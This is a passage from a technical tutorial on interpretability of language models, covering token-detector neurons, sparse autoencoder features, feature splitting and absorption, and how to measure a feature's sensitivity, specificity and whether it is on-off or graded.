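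They define a token detector as a neuron that fires almost only on a small group of tokens, and on almost every occurrence of each. The definition has three steps. First, five or fewer tokens must account for at least 95% of the neuron's firings. Second, they drop any of these tokens on which the neuron fires less than 95% of the time. Third, the remaining tokens must still account for at least 95% of the firings. For example, suppose 70% of a neuron's firings are on "weather" and 28% are on "Weather", but the neuron fires on only 60% of the occurrences of "Weather". It passes the first step, loses "Weather" at the second, and fails the third because "weather" accounts for only 70% of its firings.

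The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". In smaller models the number per layer rises and then falls with depth, while models with 13 billion parameters or more have many detectors from the first layer. Each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below it don't. In the largest model, each layer covers at most about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together cover over 10,000, so a search of one layer would miss most of them. The 350-million-parameter model is an exception. It has no dead neurons, and its neurons don't concentrate on a few tokens to a comparable degree. It applies layer normalisation after each attention and MLP block instead of before, so whether this kind of search works at all may depend on a small design choice.

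A token detector ignores context, so at best it could fire after every `>`, whereas the closing-tag feature needs a three-token detector. Voita and colleagues extended their counts to sequences of two and three tokens, treating a sequence as a trigger if the neuron was active at its last token. They found the same trends, with a wider gap between large and small models.

When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. They also projected this vector onto the vocabulary to see which tokens' scores it raises and lowers. One neuron in layer 5 fires on "weather", raises "patterns" and "conditions", and lowers "weather" itself. For over 80% of token detectors, the vector points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron. They suggest that the model removes the current token because the residual stream starts as that token's embedding and has to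 end as a prediction of the next one. If so, part of an early neuron's apparent effect on the prediction may only cancel the current token's embedding.

Some neurons that switch cleanly on and off respond to position in the text rather than to particular tokens. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten neurons each fire in their own set of position ranges, whatever the text, and together they cover every position. If a candidate's examples all come from the start of documents, it may be a positional neuron.

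### Why a neuron may cover two contexts

In the example from Bricken and colleagues with four equally common contexts, a single on-off neuron did better by firing in two of them than in one. The reason becomes clearer if we write the loss as the uncertainty about the context that remains once we know whether the neuron is on:

$$\mathcal{L} = H - h(q), \qquad h(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the contexts, which is $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$, and $q$ is the share of the text on which the neuron fires. If the neuron fires on one context, $q = \tfrac14$ and $h = 0.562$, so the loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on two, $q = \tfrac12$ and $h = 0.693$, so the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss depends only on $q$, so the neuron does equally well whether its two contexts are related or not, and it does best when it fires half the time.

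The result depends on how common the contexts are. If the first context makes up half of the text and the others a sixth each, a neuron that fires only in the first has a loss of 0.55, and firing in a second context as well raises the loss to 0.61. Closing paragraph tags make up much less than half of all text, so a single neuron would have a lower loss if it also fired in other contexts.

Having many neurons in a layer doesn't always remove the incentive for a neuron to fire in several contexts. With four contexts, A to D, one neuron could fire in A and B and another in A and C. Together they identify every context, so the loss can approach zero. If each neuron fires in only one context, the other two contexts remain indistinguishable and the loss is $\tfrac12 \ln 2 \approx 0.35$. Neurons dedicated to single contexts do as well only when there are nearly as many neurons as contexts. Bricken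 and colleagues saw this problem when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This constraint rules out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. They concluded that forcing neurons to be sparse wouldn't make them interpretable, and turned to autoencoders, which minimise squared error instead of next-token loss and so don't necessarily have the same incentive.

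### The 2026 case for neurons

Several groups returned to neurons in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched for circuits, which are small sets of components that together carry out a task. Most of the team works at Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They scored each neuron $v$ by

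$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $m$ is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, $x$ is the sentence, and $x'$ is the same sentence with the subject changed from plural to singular or the reverse. To compute the gradient, they held the normalisation divisors, attention patterns and neuron gates fixed at their values for that sentence, which makes the model behave linearly around it.

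They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, replaced the others with their average activations, and measured how much of the logit difference survived. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, which matched circuits built from autoencoder features. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP's outputs, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger.

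This method finds candidates by their effect rather than by when they fire. For the closing-tag feature, $m$ could be the logit of a line break minus that of an ordinary word, and $x'$ could contain an opening tag instead of a closing one. The results give some reason to expect more than one neuron, though, because it took a couple of hundred neurons to reproduce the model's preference even for agreement, which is a choice between two tokens.

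Single neurons can still have large effects. Arora and colleagues studied 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found a neuron whose automatic description was about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By rescaling that neuron, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the examples. The full circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons, and they hand-picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions. They list the difficulty of interpreting so many neurons as a limitation.

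Cammarata makes the strongest case for neurons. Besides the 90% of neuron poles with one main job, he estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and only 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how far one goes into weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". One neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". That is a sensible extension of one idea, but the neuron could fail a strict token rule like the one for OPT, because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy". A neuron with "one job" in Cammarata's sense is therefore worth investigating, but it may still be far from a switch for one token.

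The companion study by Tigges and colleagues tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts). Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Neurons in this model multiply two quantities, so their activations can be positive or negative, and "active" doesn't simply mean "not zero" as it did in OPT. The study found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which are reasonable starting thresholds for a search. Given a written description of a neuron, another language model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison, because a description such as "HTML tags" would do well without distinguishing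 closing paragraph tags from other tags.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons a model needs for each token fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. The number it needs rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the larger model has so many more neurons. So "sparse" can still mean hundreds of thousands of neurons working on each prediction. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity also came from the way the model sorts tokens among experts. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

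Work at Anthropic suggests reading a neuron's output as well as its inputs. Shone and Dunlap point out that the automatic description of when a neuron fires doesn't mention John for the neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author, so anyone searching the descriptions for that name would miss it. They also found that neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, so one method of reading them can work for most of the network. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons using their most strongly activating passages, their automatic descriptions and the tokens they promote. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons seem to be an easy source of candidates,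 though many will be imprecise.

### What a dictionary contains

The 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues is the best-documented search of a dictionary for features of this kind. They ran 40 million passages through their one-layer transformer, sampled 250 positions from each, and trained autoencoders on just over 8 billion of the resulting activation vectors, which had one entry for each of the 512 neurons. The autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 512 features to 131,072, or 256 per neuron. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features, of which 168 never fired in 100 million examples and 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million.

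Replacing the MLP's activations with this dictionary's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to lowering the loss. The largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. A team member rated features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which, using examples from across the full range of activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. But a one-layer model with 512 neurons is an extreme case, and the 2026 results come from models with far more neurons.

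Many of the features are context features, which fire throughout a kind of text, such as DNA sequences, Arabic script or base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols). Even more are token-in-context features, which fire on a particular token in a particular context, such as "the" in mathematics or `<` in HTML. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in different contexts. Single-token features fire on one token wherever it occurs. Trigram features respond to short sequences, and one of them predicts the "19" in "COVID-19".

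Some of the most switch-like features reproduce memorised text. In the larger dictionaries, a series of features fires in turn on the words of "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a phrase from the licences at the top of many open-source files. Bricken and colleagues describe these features as relatively binary and specific to one situation. Each predicts essentially one continuation, so none has to maintain the kind of fixed ratio that makes the closing-tag feature difficult. Another feature fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and predicts the full stop that follows. It fires on 0.02% of tokens, which reflects how much scientific writing the training data contains.

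In the study's smallest dictionary, four HTML features form a loop in which each one raises the probability of tokens that activate the next. Together they can generate text such as `<div>`, a line break, two tabs and `<span>`. An investigator looking for a closing-tag feature might start with these four, although none is known to be specific to closing *paragraph* tags. The corresponding system in the 4,096-feature dictionary is much more complicated.

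### How dictionary size changes the features

The HTML features became more complicated because of feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. The 512-feature dictionary has one base64 feature, the 4,096-feature dictionary has three, and the 16,384-feature dictionary has many more.

Of the three base64 features, one fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. These two predict similar tokens, but the digit feature predicts another digit much less strongly. This is because the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit on its own must be followed by something else. The third feature had no obvious pattern until the researchers noticed that it responds strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Anyone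 who tested it only as "a base64 feature" would have blamed poor sensitivity when it didn't fire on other base64 strings.

Splitting may also explain some single-token features. In small dictionaries, one feature fires on every " P" that begins a word. This is odd because the model could learn what usually follows " P" through the direct path from embedding to unembedding, without using the MLP. In larger dictionaries, the feature splits into many features that fire on " P" in different contexts and affect the prediction differently. According to Bricken and colleagues, the model had these narrower features all along, but the small dictionary was too small to separate them.

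Narrower features support narrower sets of words. The general feature for "the" in mathematical writing supports words like "denominator" and "theorem". A larger dictionary has a feature for "the" in machine learning, which supports "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in gravitation and field theory, which supports "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". Some features merge as others split, so they don't form a neat tree.

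Because of this, determination scores are comparable only between features that cover a similar range of text. The score, defined in the previous section, is the information that the rest of the context carries about the next token while the feature is on. When a feature's firings are divided among narrower features, their average score, weighted by how often each fires, equals the original score minus the information carried by which narrower feature is on. The average therefore can't be higher than the original score. In the earlier example, a feature with two kinds of context scored 0.074 nats. If a larger dictionary has one feature for each kind, both score zero, although the model hasn't changed. A feature that fires in only one passage would automatically score zero.

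### Does "the" in physics need its own feature?

Bricken and colleagues argue that a model would make blunter predictions if it represented "the" and "physics" separately and combined them as needed, because the logits would then be the sum of a contribution from each. Separate representations would otherwise seem more efficient.

For example, suppose that after "the" in general text, "Lagrangian" is 100 times less likely than "end". A physics context should multiply the odds of "Lagrangian" against "end" by 20 after most words, but by 400 after "the". If the model has separate features for "the" and for physics, the physics feature multiplies the odds by the same factor after every word. If that factor is 20, which is right for most words, the odds after "the" are 1 to 5, and "Lagrangian" gets 17% of the probability the two words share instead of the correct 80%. A feature for "the" in physics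 can fix this by adding $\ln 20 \approx 3$ to the difference between the two logits.

The argument shows that the model must have something that responds to the combination. The model could still have separate features for "the" and "physics", with a third that supplies only the correction.

The rival explanation is that the autoencoder creates the combined feature. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics" along two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active at strength 1. Two dictionary features can reconstruct the sum of these vectors with strengths that add up to 2. A single feature pointing along the diagonal reconstructs it just as well with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of the strengths, so it favours the combined feature even though the model represents the two separately. A TopK autoencoder has a similar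 bias because the combined feature takes up one of its $k$ active features instead of two. A larger dictionary has room for more of these combinations, so splitting by itself is weak evidence that the model has combined features.

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the model probably has some combined features. One way to check a particular case is to compare the combined feature's logit weights with the sum of the weights for a general "the" feature and a general physics feature. If they match, the two general features could supply everything the combined feature does. The same check applies to a feature for `>` in HTML.

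### Features that come from the text

A dictionary can also contain clean features that reflect the training text more than anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of the transformer, which keeps the distribution of weights but destroys what the model learned. An autoencoder trained on the shuffled model still produced many single-token features, for tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". The researchers could make little sense of its other features, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts like code.

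Single-token features are easy to find because even a scrambled network gives each token its own embedding, so activations at the same token tend to be similar. Between two transformers trained from different random starting points, the median feature's activations had a correlation of 0.72 with the closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But a feature that merely tracks a common token would also appear in both models. Sensible effects on the model's output are better evidence than such a match, because the autoencoder is trained only on activations.

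Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimated that in a widely used set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They argue that this happens because some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others, and so dominate the autoencoder's training, and because the last few tokens largely determine the activations. In GPT-2 Small, keeping only the last three tokens generally gave a good approximation of the activations. A closing paragraph tag is a short, common sequence, so an autoencoder might well have a feature for it even if the model did not treat it specially.

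Their remedy is a lookup table with one learned vector for each token $t$. In the notation used earlier, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t).$$

Each table entry starts as the activation the model produces for that token with no other text before it. The table supplies what all occurrences of the token share, so the features only have to account for what the context adds. In the resulting dictionaries, fewer than 5% of features responded to any single token, and about 25% fewer active features were needed for the same reconstruction quality. The researchers rated 20 features from each dictionary for complexity, from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning), without knowing which dictionary they came from. The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK autoencoders, though they caution that the sample is small.

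In the closing-tag search, the table would absorb whatever is common to every `>`, so a feature that still fired after closing paragraph tags would have to reflect the earlier tokens. But the table also absorbs any single-token feature that the model actually computes, so finding those would require examining the table itself.

*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) counted features that fire on one vocabulary item and its variants among 3.5 million features from five models. They were concentrated in layer 0, the first layer, and GPT-2 Small shifted sharply in its early layers from single-token features to features that combine several tokens. The token detectors in OPT were also in the early part of the network. The number of single-token features also varied greatly with the type of autoencoder. In layer 0, they were about 46 times as common in Gemma Scope, which sets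 activations below a learned threshold to zero, as in Llama Scope, which uses TopK. These dictionaries come from different models, so the type of autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a dictionary with few single-token features doesn't show that the model has few. It may be worth repeating a failed search with another type of autoencoder, or among the neurons of the same layer.

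## Checking when a feature fires

Searching neurons or dictionaries produces candidates and guesses about what they respond to. To test a guess, an investigator writes a rule for the context, applies the rule and the feature to the same large sample of text, and counts how often they agree. The rule must not refer to the feature, because agreement would then be guaranteed. For the closing-tag feature, the rule could be that the text up to and including the current token ends in `</p>`. Checking characters is safer than checking tokens, because a tokeniser may merge the end of a tag with the line break after it.

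Specificity is the share of the feature's firings that occur in the context, and sensitivity is the share of the context on which the feature fires. Machine-learning papers usually call these precision and recall. In medicine, "specificity" means the share of healthy people who test negative, a different measure that is misleading here, as an example below shows. Bricken and colleagues put more weight on specificity because a feature that fires only in one rare context can't be polysemantic in the usual way.

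### Scoring a context

Bricken and colleagues tested four features of their one-layer transformer, which fire on Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew. They chose these contexts because simple rules can recognise them. Each rule is a log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a string $s$ is in the context with how probable it is in the training text as a whole:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}.$$

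A positive score means the string is more typical of the context than of text in general. $P(s)$ is the product of the overall frequencies of the tokens in $s$. They used a logarithm because they expected features to track log-likelihoods, since features add to the logits. A feature may also respond to earlier tokens, so they took the highest score among strings of different lengths that end at the current token.

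For DNA, they treated the text as random letters, with a probability of 1/4 each for A, T, C and G. Suppose the text is the token `AGT` followed by the token `GCC`, and each makes up one in a million tokens overall. The probability of this text is $(1/4)^6 \approx 0.00024$ as DNA and $10^{-12}$ as ordinary text, so the score is about 19. They scored at least two tokens at a time because a single token such as `CAT` would also score well in a sentence about cats.

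The base64 score works the same way, with a probability of 1/64 for each of the 64 permitted characters and $10^{-10}$ for any other. The word "the" uses only permitted characters, but its score is negative because it is far more common in English than in random base64, where three characters spell "the" about once in 262,000 tries.

Arabic and Hebrew have their own blocks of Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's scripts. This makes them easy to recognise, and Bayes' rule simplifies the ratio:

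$$\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}.$$

The numerator is 1 if every character is Arabic and $10^{-10}$ otherwise. Arabic makes up 0.13% of tokens, so a fully Arabic string scores about 6.6 and any other string of complete characters scores about $-16.4$, which makes the score a yes-or-no test. Tokenisers often split Arabic letters in two, so some tokens hold only part of a character. For these, the researchers instead sampled occurrences of the token and used the fraction that came from Arabic text.

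### When the feature and the score disagree

Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires, and an even larger share of those on which it fires strongly. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the score was 0.74. The correlation was 0.8 for the DNA feature, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. Correlation depends on specificity, sensitivity and firing strength together, so a low value doesn't show which of them is the problem, or whether the problem is the score itself.

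The base64 figure seems to be low mostly for that reason. Hexadecimal strings contain only digits and the letters A to F, all of which base64 permits, and they look nothing like ordinary text, so their base64 score is positive. But the dictionary has a separate feature for hexadecimal, which fires on those strings instead of the base64 feature. This lowers the correlation, although it would not with a stricter score.

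The DNA score, by contrast, is too strict. It rejects `TGG AGT` because of the space, but the feature fires on it. The feature also fires on the punctuation just before the DNA in `5'-TCT`, and removing the feature there makes the model worse at predicting the letters that follow. In all but two of the disagreements that Bricken and colleagues sampled, the feature correctly indicated whether DNA was present. In the one case where only the score was positive, the text was DNA and the feature began firing on the next token.

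Some of the misses are real, but other features cover them. The Arabic feature stayed off at five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (the Arabic equivalent of "the"), and another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. When a letter takes up two tokens, the main feature fires only on the second token, and a third feature fires on the first token. Hebrew has a similar pair of features. The Hebrew score counts spaces and punctuation as non-Hebrew even within a Hebrew sentence, which makes the feature look less specific than it is. The Arabic score has the same flaw, so the Arabic feature's true specificity may be above 81%.

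It is therefore worth reading a sample of disagreements in both directions before judging a feature by its score. If this leads to a better rule, the new rule needs testing on fresh text, because a rule adjusted to fit one sample will look good on that sample.

### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

A million tokens of the training text contain about 1,300 Arabic tokens. Bricken and colleagues did not report the feature's sensitivity, so assume that it is 70%. The feature then fires on 910 of the Arabic tokens and misses 390. If those 910 are 81% of its firings, it fires about 1,123 times in all, and 213 of the firings are false alarms. A common way to combine the two shares is F1, their harmonic mean:

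$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.81 \times 0.70}{0.81 + 0.70} \approx 0.75.$$

The assumption of 70% is at least plausible. For a rare context, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables is close to the square root of specificity times sensitivity. That gives 0.75 here, and the measured correlation was 0.74. This agreement is only weak evidence, because the measured correlation also depends on how strongly the feature fires.

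Accuracy, the share of all tokens that the feature classifies correctly, would be 99.94%. This is less impressive when compared with the accuracy of two useless features.

| Feature | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic feature, assuming 70% sensitivity | 910 | 213 | 390 | 99.94% | 0.75 |
| Never fires | 0 | 0 | 1,300 | 99.87% | 0 |
| Fires on all Arabic and 1% of other text | 1,300 | 9,987 | 0 | 99.00% | 0.21 |

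Nearly all the tokens are easy negatives, so they dominate any score that counts them. The last feature would also have a specificity of 99% in the medical sense, meaning it would stay silent on 99% of non-Arabic tokens, although only about one in nine of its firings is on Arabic. F1 does not count the easy negatives. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial activations with known features, also scores dictionary features by precision, recall and F1, and counts any activation above zero as firing.

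For the same reason, the context should be about as common in the sample as it is in real text. The last feature in the table, with 100% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would look almost perfect on a test set with equal numbers of Arabic and other tokens. The sample also has to be large, because ten thousand tokens would contain only about 13 Arabic ones, perhaps all from one document.

### Contexts without a simple rule

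Most contexts are harder to define than DNA, but a language model can label the text for them. In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering* (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2024), Turner, Jermyn and Batson asked Claude to rate 160,000 snippets of text from 0 to 10 for their relevance to a concept. They then checked whether Claude 3 Sonnet features with matching labels fired anywhere in the most relevant snippets. They tested features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. A fourth feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare to test.

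The features mostly didn't fire. For example, Claude rated a passage about the growth of nerve fibres 10, but the brain sciences feature didn't fire anywhere in it. This is a poor result on a lenient test, since a feature passed if it fired on just one of a snippet's 128 tokens. Other features covered some of the missed instances, including one that tends to fire close to the word "brain", but the researchers couldn't find interpretable features to account for every clear instance of a concept. One feature's sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to how well the whole dictionary represents a concept.

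### Misses that examples can't show

The features in that study had labels that looked right, because researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. All of these passages are firings. If one feature fires on every closing paragraph tag and another on a tenth of them, the top twenty examples may be closing tags for both. Examples can show the share of firings that are in the context, but getting from there to sensitivity takes two more numbers:

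$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{specificity} \times \frac{\text{how often the feature fires}}{\text{how often the context occurs}}.$$

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for misses without writing a rule or a description. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it fires and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, write ten new passages like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. They left out descriptions because automatically generated ones tend to be too general, so if a feature stays off on text that matches its description, the description may be wrong.

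The study started with 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million, trained on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. After filtering, 2,061 features remained, and 1,347 of these scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability. Most of the 1,347 had high sensitivity, but 82 fired on five or fewer of the ten new passages, and 23 fired on two or fewer. Ten passages is a small sample. A feature with a true sensitivity of 80% would fire on five or fewer about 3% of the time, so chance could explain a good part of the 82, but not the 23 that fired on two or fewer.

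The generated passages might have failed to activate a feature because they were bad imitations of its real examples. Human raters checked this by comparing new passages with the real examples, without knowing where the new ones came from. They called 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it, so bad imitation doesn't explain most of the failures. A smaller problem is that some passages put the key word at the very start, where the feature has little context. This may explain three of the eight interpretable features that never fired on the new text.

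Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, and Tian and colleagues saw the same trend in seven types of autoencoder. These averages probably overstate sensitivity, because the study left out features that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The second filter alone removed 51% of the features from the smaller dictionaries and 79% from the largest.

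The test also measures something narrower than the Arabic score does. A feature that fires on letters in base64 but not on digits would do well, because the marked tokens in the new passages would also be letters, but it would do worse against a rule that covers all base64 text. To check whether a feature matches its label, an investigator needs to compare it with such a rule.

In a TopK autoencoder, competition for the $k$ active places causes further misses. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often GPT-2 features stayed on after rewording the text without changing its meaning. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered this rate by 14.8 percentage points for their rarer features, while dictionary size changed it by only about 2 points. Features just above the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those furthest above it 0.6% of the time.

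This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues' findings that larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity and that more active features were associated with higher sensitivity. The studies used different tests and mostly different autoencoders, which may be enough to explain the conflict. The later study also uses "rare" in an unusual way, for features that fire on 0.5% to 5% of the text. The Arabic feature is rarer than that. Rewording is also a poor test for a feature tied to exact tokens, such as a closing paragraph tag, because they can't be paraphrased.

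### Feature absorption

Some misses happen because autoencoders are trained to keep few features active. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always known. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that seems to mean "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on the word "short", although the model can spell "short" and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) can identify its first letter. A feature for variants of "short" fires instead.

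The "short" feature was supplying the first-letter information instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "S" direction. Chanin and colleagues then prompted the model to name the word's first letter and measured the logit of "S" minus the average logit of the other letters. Removing the "short" feature lowered this difference far more than removing any other feature. After they took the probe's direction out of the "short" feature, removing the rest of it had no significant effect, so the model was getting the first letter from the part along the probe's direction. They call this feature absorption.

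They also proved that training can favour it. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. Whenever $f_2$ is present, so is $f_1$. Absorption by an amount $\delta$ between 0 and 1 changes the two dictionary features as follows:

| Dictionary feature | Direction it reads | Direction it writes |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
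| "Short" | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

On "short", the first feature has strength $1-\delta$ and the second has strength 1. Together they write

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2,$$

so the reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$. The sum of the strengths is $2 - \delta$, so the sparsity penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the "S" feature is completely off. The proof lets the second written direction grow longer than 1, which real autoencoders often forbid. With its length fixed at 1, the sum becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls, from 2 to 1.41.

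Small trained autoencoders behaved as the proof predicts. An autoencoder trained on four features that fired independently recovered all of them. When a narrow feature could fire only alongside a more general one, absorption appeared, including in a variant of TopK. If the general feature's strength varied, absorption was partial, and the general feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when the narrow one was also on. Partial absorption could make an on-off feature look graded.

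The same problem could affect the closing-tag feature in two ways. A general closing-tag feature might not fire on closing paragraph tags if a more specific feature covers them. That paragraph feature might in turn not fire on tags that come before a standard copyright notice, if the dictionary has a separate feature for those.

### Telling absorption from a wrong hypothesis

To detect absorption, Chanin and colleagues first find the main features that identify a word's first letter. They add features to a small classifier one at a time for as long as each raises F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, this gave two features in one dictionary, one for capitals and one for lower case. This is ordinary feature splitting, which is easy to spot and often harmless. Next, they collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fire. For each such word, they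 estimate the effect of removing each active feature. A word counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect points at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

Every autoencoder tested showed absorption, and larger and sparser ones showed more. The test probably undercounts it, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several features together take over from the original one. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers. In later layers, one can measure how much each active feature contributes to the probe's direction, but unlike the test, this doesn't show that the model uses that contribution.

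A feature can also miss words because the hypothesis about it was wrong. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, looked for the best single feature for each letter in 36 autoencoders trained on a Gemma model. Only 5% of the 936 letter-autoencoder pairs matched closely. More often, the feature covered nearly all the words that begin with the letter but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens. The feature for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to mean "B near the start". This error was easy to miss because the description "contains the letter" scored 0.78 on a test set with equal numbers from each group, while no simple description scored above 0.65 against the whole vocabulary.

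Only 19% of the words that the letter features missed were cases of absorption. Many others were non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", whose first letter the model represents only weakly. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the absorbing concept need not be a narrower version of the one it absorbs. One feature accounted for 306 of the 682 words that an S feature missed, but only 56% of the tokens it fired on began with S. The rest had "st" somewhere else, as in "isStatic". None of the 7,067 absorbing features they found fired only where the feature it replaced did. Overlap between two concepts seems to be enough for absorption, so an investigator shouldn't look for the absorbing feature only among narrower versions of the hypothesis.

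Suppose a closing-tag feature misses 200 tags out of 1,000. If all 200 are in capitals, the hypothesis was too broad, and "lower-case closing paragraph tags" will fit better. If the missed tags share no such pattern but a probe still detects them, one can then remove the other active features one by one and see whether the prediction changes. If the probe fails on the same 200, the model may not represent them as closing tags, in which case no dictionary could recover a feature for them.

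## Testing whether a feature is on-off or graded

A feature that fires on every closing paragraph tag and nowhere else may still be graded. If it fires at strength 2 on some tags and 6 on others, the difference could be noise, or it could carry information, such as how near the tag is to the end of the page. The distribution of an on-off feature's activations should have two separate peaks, and the feature should mean the same thing at every strength. Replacing all its active values with one constant should barely worsen the model's predictions. A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another, so all three are worth running.

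### Looking for two peaks

A histogram of a feature's activations can be misleading because the autoencoder's activation function can create gaps in it. With a learned threshold, even a smoothly graded feature will show a spike at zero, then a gap, then a separate group of positive values. It is safer to plot the encoder's values before it applies a ReLU, a threshold or TopK.

If a feature is rare, its upper peak will be too small to see next to the lower one. An investigator who has a rule for identifying the context can plot the readings at closing tags separately from all other readings. If the feature is on-off, interference should spread both groups by roughly the same amount. A much wider spread at closing tags would suggest that the feature's strength varies for some reason other than interference.

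The threshold between "on" and "off" usually belongs above the midpoint. For example, suppose the reading averages 1 at closing tags and 0 elsewhere, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$ in both cases, and closing tags make up a share $\pi = 0.001$ of tokens. The peaks are almost seven standard deviations apart. Even so, a threshold of 0.5 gives about 430 false firings per million tokens alongside 1,000 correct ones, because so many tokens have a chance to cross it by accident. The threshold with the fewest total errors is

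$$t = \frac12 + \sigma^2 \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \approx 0.66,$$

which gives about 6 false firings and 11 misses. Real interference probably has more extreme values than this, so the best threshold may be higher still. It should come from one sample of text and face its test on another.

### What weak firings mean

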